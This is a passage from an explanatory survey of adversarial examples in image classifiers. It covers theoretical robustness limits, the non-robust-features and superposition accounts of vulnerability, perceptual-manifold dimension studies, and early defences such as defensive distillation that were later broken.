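For η = 2L, this is 83%. A typical picture has length √d on the same scale, so the change is small relative to the picture when d is large and L is not. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that when two classifiers rarely disagree, many of these small changes work against both, which may help explain why attacks transfer from one classifier to another.

To estimate the limit, they used a generator with d = 100, trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated that, for a quarter of its images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length would alter any classifier's answer. An adversarially trained network's answer changed at 0.2%, a fiftieth of that. If the generator is a fair model of CIFAR-10, this theorem leaves much room for more robust classifiers.

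### Whether image datasets are concentrated

Researchers can estimate concentration from a sample of real images. They look for a region that contains, say, 5% of the images and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget of it. A classifier that was wrong only in that region would be as robust as a 5% error rate allows.

Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST and found a region that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a random digit to the nearest mistake was only 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method with mathematical guarantees and also found a large gap between the best models and the limit in most settings.

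Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, got much better estimates by using regions on one side of a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.2% of the images that grew to only 6.3% when they added every image within 8/255 of it. Concentration would therefore permit a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, compared with about 82% from the older method. They concluded that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on the datasets they tested. However, the 93.7% figure assumes a classifier that gives the true label everywhere outside the region, and they leave open whether anyone could train one.

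Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that such a region looks nothing like a real classifier's mistakes. In an example with two clusters of points, the best region is at the far end of one cluster, where the correct label is obvious, but real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous pictures. Zhang and Evans measured ambiguity using a dataset in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. Their ambiguity score runs from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone chooses the same other label. The average over all test images was below 0.1, but the images that the best robust models misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23.

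When Zhang and Evans required the region to be at least as ambiguous as this, the estimated limit for a classifier with 8% error fell from 90% to about 82%. The best model in their comparison reached 66%. The 82% comes from a heuristic search over box-shaped regions, a type that Prescott and colleagues had easily beaten. A better search could only raise it, so it isn't a proven limit, although Zhang and Evans describe it as the most one can hope for.

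*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. It notes that images are unevenly distributed and that human perception does not follow a pixel norm.

A newer result applies the geometry to the networks' own classes instead of the distribution of images. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid's boundary is approximately

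(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

Measurements on real networks suggest that they are fragile because their classes extend in too many directions, and the formula supports this idea. But the formula describes random points and randomly placed ellipsoids. Even the smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual L2 budget, so the model does not explain the much smaller changes that fool real networks.

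### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

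Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can push every weak feature against the label, which centres their average on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that relies on this average then gets 0.1% of examples right. The attack barely changes the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

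The limit for other classifiers comes from cases where the two kinds of feature conflict. On ordinary data, the strong feature points to the wrong class 5% of the time. A classifier that follows it in those cases makes a mistake. If the classifier has 99% clean accuracy, it can follow the strong feature in at most 0.01/0.05, or a fifth, of them. Under attack, the weak features always look like those of the opposite class, so the same conflict arises in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier has no way to tell an attacked example from an ordinary conflict, and it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

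(0.95/0.05) × 0.01 = 19%

If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

Whether photographs contain features like these is an empirical question. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST, where adding weaker features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. They also saw clean accuracy fall when they trained networks adversarially on full image datasets. The theorem would explain this fall, but a flawed training method would too.

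Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, favour the second explanation. They argue that the conflict arises when classes overlap or nearly touch. To check whether real classes do, they measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Attack budget |
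|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy pictures in the last two datasets. All of the distances are more than twice the budget, which is what a robust classifier needs. Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is perfectly accurate under every change smaller than r, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the standard budget.

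The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. In high dimensions, sampled points are nearly always far apart, even when the classes they come from overlap. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two random data points typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, far more than the attacker's budget of 0.06. So any sample of practical size would pass the separation test, even though no classifier for that dataset is both robust and 99% accurate. The nearest-class rule also requires the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has taken.

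Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy on the full distribution of images. The measurements do show that nothing in the benchmark images rules out a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Networks trained with the robust methods they tested were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

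### The cost in data, parameters and computation

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to find. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require more training data. In their example, the two classes are overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. According to the summary in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes on the order of √d examples. For a CIFAR-sized image, √d is about 55. Photographs do not form two simple clouds, so the theorem gives no figure for them.

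However, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also proved that, for a broad range of problems, a learner with unlimited computing time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples if one exists. The problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied amounts to a choice among 2ᵈ possible distributions. If each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, about d examples are enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and it stresses the amount of training data.

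The number of parameters may matter as well. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), considered models with p parameters that fit n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. They proved that for such a model, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/p)

Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the maximum rate at which the model's output changes as the input changes. A model can fit n examples of d values each with roughly n parameters, but the bound on Lip(f) is then √d. Reducing the bound to a constant takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million.

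That figure is only a rough guide. The law assumes noisy labels and data drawn from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of such distributions, and CIFAR-10 does not seem to be concentrated in the pixel distances that Prescott and colleagues measured. If images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, the relevant d is smaller and so is the required model. A model can also have a steep slope somewhere without typical images having adversarial examples nearby. Even a model with enough parameters may be fragile, because having enough is necessary for smoothness but does not guarantee it.

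Computing time may also be an obstacle. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn, though not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Such algorithms learn from approximate averages over the data rather than from individual examples, and many standard learning methods work this way. For these algorithms, robust learning can therefore be exponentially harder than ordinary learning. But the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs is hard in the same way.

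### Human vision as an existence proof

A common reply to all these limits is that a robust classifier must be possible, because people recognise objects accurately and small changes to pixels do not fool them. Experiments have since tested how well people resist such changes. If people mostly do resist them, the argument has consequences for the theorems.

People also make mistakes, and they disagree about some CIFAR-10 images. If photographs were as concentrated as points on a high-dimensional sphere, those mistakes would make people as easy to fool as networks. Human robustness therefore suggests that photographs are not this concentrated, which agrees with the measurements by Prescott and colleagues. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if it takes large changes to fool people, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. The limit on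 robustness for their own generator, which has 100 inputs, is high enough to be consistent with human robustness.

The argument is partly circular, however. The labels in image datasets come from people, and researchers choose perturbation budgets that they expect to leave people's answers unchanged, so human judgment is robust by that standard almost by definition. The stability of people's categories under these changes is still informative about images, but people are not an independent classifier that has passed the same test as a network.

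Human vision is also consistent with a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. On their artificial dataset, a person might resemble the classifier that uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Human vision suggests that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, but not necessarily with the accuracy of the best networks.

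It also leaves open how much data a learner needs. Human vision is the product of evolution and of years of watching moving objects from many angles, while a CIFAR-10 network learns from 50,000 small, still pictures. The brain does show that a physical system, once developed, can recognize objects robustly and quickly. The hardness result of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn concerns finding a robust classifier, and evolution may have done much of that search over hundreds of millions of years. No theorem yet establishes how many photographs, or how much computation, a machine would need to match human robustness.

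## Experiments on why networks are vulnerable

The theorems allow for image classifiers far more robust than any network built so far, so high dimension alone does not explain why today's networks fail. Researchers have looked for the cause in the shape of the functions that networks compute, in the training images, and in how networks store what they learn. A complete explanation would also have to explain why attacks transfer between networks.

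### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, so thousands of tiny pixel changes add up as they do in a linear classifier. If that were the full explanation, the gradient would be almost the same everywhere within the budget, and one large step along it would work as well as many small ones. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many steps work better, as in the white-box attacks on ResNet-50 described earlier.

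Linear classifiers can also be very robust. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made a dataset of black (−1) and white (+1) images with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell black from white in this dataset even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after its first pass through the data, but by the end of training a change of 0.01 reversed its classification of almost every test image.

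Near-linearity therefore explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training makes a network sensitive to them. Salvatore and colleagues cite a different geometric idea, by Tanay and Griffin, who argued in 2016 that the boundary between classes tilts along directions in which real images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

### Robust and non-robust features

Sensitivity to faint patterns may also help a network classify ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain patterns that people cannot make out but that distinguish one class from another. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the visible ones.

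In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if it keeps some of this link after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

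E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse the prediction.

The artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust features. Its strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and an attacker who may change each number by 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features, once scaled, has a higher usefulness of about 0.95, so training for accuracy alone favours it, but the same attacker can reduce its usefulness to about −0.95.

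Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether attacks on real photographs work by altering features of this kind. The alternative was that attacks exploit accidental quirks of a particular network, which have no connection with what distinguishes a cat from a dog. They tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on a standard set of images, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In another it follows a fixed rule, such as moving every image to the next class in the list, so that cats become deer.
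3. Attack each image, within a small budget, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label. A person sees an ordinary picture of a cat with the label "deer".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

If attacks exploited only quirks, the new network would learn nothing about real deer from these images. The test accuracies were much higher than that predicts:

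| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned the features people see in the altered images would classify every test cat as a deer and score close to zero. The actual accuracy of 43.7% means the faint changes carried enough information about real deer to compete with the visible cats.

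In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal activations for both. They then gave the adjusted picture the training image's label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks, was accurate and partly robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

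This second result has held up less well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. The relabelled datasets gave accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, in line with the original finding. The network trained on "robust" pictures kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255, against 3.7% for an ordinary network, but only 2.0% at the usual 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Changing the training images can thus add some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does.

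Ilyas and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for two overlapping clouds of points. An accurate classifier relies heavily on directions in which each cloud is narrow, since a small difference in position there is strong evidence about the class. An attacker limited by L2 distance can move a point equally far in every direction, but needs the least movement to change its classification in the narrow ones. Adversarial training leaves the estimated centres of the clouds unchanged but makes the classifier treat the clouds as wider than they are, especially in the narrow directions, so it relies on those directions less.

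### Why features would explain transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the images, two networks trained on similar images will tend to learn the same ones, so a change that adds "deer" features for one network will also add them for the other. Ilyas and colleagues therefore predicted that network designs that are better at learning the features a ResNet-50 uses would also be easier to fool with attacks made for a ResNet-50.

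They trained five designs on images that they had altered to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. As predicted, the designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. Five designs are few for establishing a trend, but the prediction was specific and could easily have been wrong.

### The replies of 2019

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with responses from its authors. Several commenters had run new experiments.

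Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the random-label dataset contained faint traces of robust features. An attack that pushes a dog picture towards "cat" may make it slightly more catlike in ways that people could recognise if the change were larger. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features that had passed a mathematical check for robustness. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so robust features explain part of the random-label result. A better classifier might have found more. On the fixed-rule dataset, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features probably account for most of the accuracy gained from training on that dataset.

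*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong and trained a new network on them, which reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another trial, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

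Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network passes what it has learned to another through the labels it assigns. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this description but say that the first network is passing on useful features. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often have green backgrounds, a second network trained on that wrong label still learns a true association between green and frogs. Wallace's trials show that training on wrong labels can produce good accuracy even without adversarial changes. This weakens an inference that relies on the effect being special to adversarial changes, but it does not explain how a barely visible change can carry so much information.

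Nakkiran's objection was the most direct. Besides the black and white images, he designed an attack meant to leave useful features alone. At each step it pushes the image towards the target class for one network and towards the correct class for ten other networks with the same design. It minimises

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. A change that added real deer features would affect all eleven networks, so the attack has to find something particular to f. Nakkiran compared it with standard PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with each attack.

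| Measurement | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produce the target class in f | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that produce the same class in a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled images: test accuracy with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on relabelled images: test accuracy with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Adversarial examples without useful features therefore exist, and an attacker who looks for them can find them for nearly every image. They hardly transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns only the visible content, so it calls cats deer. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example depends on useful features. They said Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because when the attack largely stopped fooling other networks, its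 images also stopped being useful for training.

Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their fixed-rule dataset follow the non-robust features more than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's version with standard PGD, networks followed the visible features more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. With L2 attacks at a budget of 2.5, they followed the non-robust features more, but only by 33.2% to 27.3%. How strongly networks prefer non-robust features seems to depend on the attack that produced the images.

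### How many attacks use real features

Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of attack are. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights and measured how much each successful attack changed the copies' average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, while a score near 0 means the attack exploits a bug specific to one network.

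On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255 scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are thus common among the smallest successful changes, but at the usual budget of 8/255, PGD nearly always alters something that all the copies respond to. On an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 still scored below 0.1.

This measure uses transfer between copies to identify real features, so it cannot also be evidence that features cause transfer, but other tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to attacked images. Images from ordinary attacks kept their target label 95% of the time, while 86% of images from a Nakkiran-style attack went back to the correct label.

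The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but a change of about 0.013 per pixel was still enough to manipulate features, the same as for an ordinary network. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051.

### Whether the features are useful beyond one training method

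All these experiments used supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reasoned that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that need no labels:

- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for differently edited copies of one picture,
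- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches, and
- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust datasets with the activation-matching method of Ilyas and colleagues, trained a network on each, and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal activations. They reported accuracy as a fraction of what the same training method achieves on natural images. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, training on the non-robust dataset gave 0.645 with supervised learning, but 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Training on the robust dataset gave between 0.672 and 0.880 with all four methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

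The other methods have little chance of succeeding in this experiment. Each picture in the non-robust dataset looks like an unrelated photograph and carries only a faint pattern that matches its label. A method that fills in hidden patches, and never sees the labels, is likely to learn the visible photograph and discard the pattern. The low scores show that these methods do not pick up non-robust features from such pictures, but the features could still predict the labels of natural images, which is all that the definition of Ilyas and colleagues requires.

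Li and colleagues' transfer tests, which started from natural images, provide better evidence. Attacks transferred well among three supervised designs, but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained by contrastive learning. If the images alone determined which fragile features a network learns, the training method should not matter this much. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues had similarly written that perhaps only certain designs can learn these features.

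Nobody has a good description of the features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts of the dataset. A network could respond strongly to a few pixels of whisker that a person would never notice in isolation.

### Superposition

Another group of researchers looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer of a network describes an image with a list of numbers called activations. A common simplification treats the list, h, as a sum of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, one per feature, each multiplied by the strength a of that feature in the image. Later layers can read feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

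vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the sum on the right is zero and the reading is exact. But a layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 such directions. Networks appear to store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because few features are present in any one picture, so the interference in the sum usually stays small.

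An attacker can exploit the overlap between feature directions by changing many features slightly at once. Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 others. Raising one of those features by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the cat reading, but raising all 400 by 0.05 adds 2. The total length of that change is just 1, and raising the cat feature itself by the same amount would add only 1. The strong cat reading therefore comes from features that have nothing to do with cats, which would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise.

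Elhage and colleagues proposed this link in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features such a network stores. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different levels of rarity and found that vulnerability rose with the number of stored features per activation, except for a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. In the two networks they compared in detail, the robust one had about half as much interference between features.

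Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real image networks is indirect, because nobody can count the features in a real network or control how much they overlap. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, as expected if those versions have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351.

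The non-robust features account suggests another change that would reduce the autoencoder's error, although Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of one. A network that stops using thousands of fragile features has less to store, so its activations are easier to rebuild, whether or not the remaining features overlap.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input is a list of numbers, each number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer, recalculated from the altered numbers, stays the same.

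For this network they could calculate the most effective change from class j to class k. It is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions in which the network reads the two classes. The changes that PGD found pointed almost exactly this way, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed.

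Experiments on the same task suggest that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data lead different networks to overlap the same features. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks settled into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

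Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on photographs and checked whether overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car might also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The final layer of an ordinary network has far more than ten dimensions, and these networks are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes in that layer cannot be the main reason for their vulnerability. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the features there have no known labels and are much harder to measure.

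Stevinson and colleagues found one way for the effect to return without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can reduce the number of dimensions a network actually uses. As stronger penalties reduced this number from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Perceptual manifolds

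Salvatore and colleagues set aside what happens inside the network and asked how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They call the set of all images that a network assigns to class c with more than 90% confidence the perceptual manifold of that class:

{ x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

An image with D values is a point in a D-dimensional space. If a network's perceptual manifold for "cat", the set of images it confidently classifies as cats, nearly fills that space, every picture of a dog must have a member of the set close by. If this hypothesis is right, robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions that lie further from a typical image.

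To sample the set, they start with an image of random noise. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the network's confidence in class c, resetting any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the confidence passes 90%. Doing this up to a million times gives a cloud of points, whose dimension they estimate in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the cloud spreads. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its principal axes, the ratio is

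(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and D if the cloud is equally wide in every direction. The other estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the chance that r₂/r₁ is less than μ is 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 for a line and about 1.035 for 20 dimensions. This method underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

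For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For the photographs in each class, the ratio was about 10 and the neighbour estimate about 20. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave equally high figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

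They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with lower dimensions by both estimates, and random images had to be changed more to enter them. Even the most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of the photographs. Most of the sampled images looked like noise, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable, including deer (dimension 80), dogs (133) and horses (140).

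### What the dimension estimates measure

Salvatore and colleagues infer that excessive dimension is the fundamental cause of adversarial examples, and that removing them requires reducing it to human levels. Their comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the human figures of 10 and 20 come from dataset photographs, and people would also accept drawings of cats, cats in false colours and cats behind heavy static. People would still accept any cat photograph after a tiny independent change to each of its 3,072 values. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images that people call cats therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, and so does the perceptual manifold of every network, however robust. The estimates instead measure how the sampled points spread out.

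That spread depends on where the sampling starts. Pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, because every pixel varies equally and independently. The sampler stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a short move, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore reflect little more than how easy the network is to fool from a noisy starting point. If the sampler instead moved dog photographs the same short distance, the "cats" it produced should have roughly the spread of dog photographs, about 10. The photographs never went through the sampler, so the figures of 3,060 and 10 come from different kinds of sample.

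The same problem affects the correlation across networks. Robust networks require larger moves from noise, and larger moves change the spread more, so robustness and the estimated dimension are likely to be somewhat correlated whatever the cause of robustness. The correlation is also not very strong. One network with 43% robust accuracy had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost the same as the completely fragile network.

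Adversarial training could also reduce the dimension and increase robustness separately, without one causing the other. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the comparison does not show the effect of dimension alone on robustness. The perceptual manifold account also does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks' "cat" regions both come close to every dog picture, a small change can move a dog picture into either region, but the same change may not work for both.

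### Where the explanations conflict, and how to separate them

Several of these accounts could be true together. Near-linearity lets small changes add up, training makes networks sensitive to non-robust features because they help predict labels, and superposition adds sensitivities that the data did not require. Any of these would produce large confident regions. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features cannot explain why robust networks compress their whole perceptual manifold. But a network that ignores thousands of faint patterns would probably need larger changes to reach high confidence, which would produce the same compression.

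Experiments on artificial tasks show that some of the causes can act alone. The classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' example has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, and it fails because relying on a fragile average improves its accuracy on the data. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, a fully robust solution exists, but the network fails because its narrow layer forces classes to overlap. Nakkiran's black and white images have neither problem, and the network fails because it fits wrong labels. Researchers do not yet know how much each cause contributes on photographs.

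Researchers disagree about whether fragility comes mainly from the images or from the network. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, any network that reaches high accuracy by ordinary training on the same photographs will tend to be fragile, regardless of how much room it has for its features. If superposition is the main cause, the same data should produce a more robust network once its features no longer have to share directions. Neither transfer nor the relabelling experiment can settle this, because superposition could explain both. Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to shared overlaps, and Gorton and Lewis argue that a new network would also learn something about real images from interfering combinations of useful features.

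A better test would vary the data and the network separately. Experimenters could generate images with and without faint patterns that predict the label, then train networks with more or less room for features on each set, keeping accuracy on unaltered images equal. If networks of every size were vulnerable only when trained on the predictive patterns, the result would favour the features account. If networks with more room were less vulnerable even when those patterns were present, it would favour superposition.

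The dimension hypothesis needs a separate experiment that trains a network only on unattacked images, with a penalty that directly reduces the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. If AutoAttack then fooled this network no more often than an adversarially trained network with manifolds of equal dimension, the result would greatly strengthen the case that high dimension causes vulnerability. If the network's accuracy under attack stayed near zero, low dimension would be only a by-product of robustness.

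## Defences that appeared to work and were later broken

A defence can score well because the attack used to test it was weak. Much of what researchers know about defences therefore comes from re-evaluations, in which other people design an attack for a published defence.

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a famous early defence, and reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each class, using a softened version of the softmax function. Removing the softening after training makes the network's scores very large, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero, as with the rescaled scores described earlier. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner calculated their loss from the scores instead of the probabilities, and their attack succeeded 100% of the time. *AUTO-ART*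 (Talluri, 2026) traces the field's arms race to this result. Carlini and Wagner then evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists as the first of several mass failures.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

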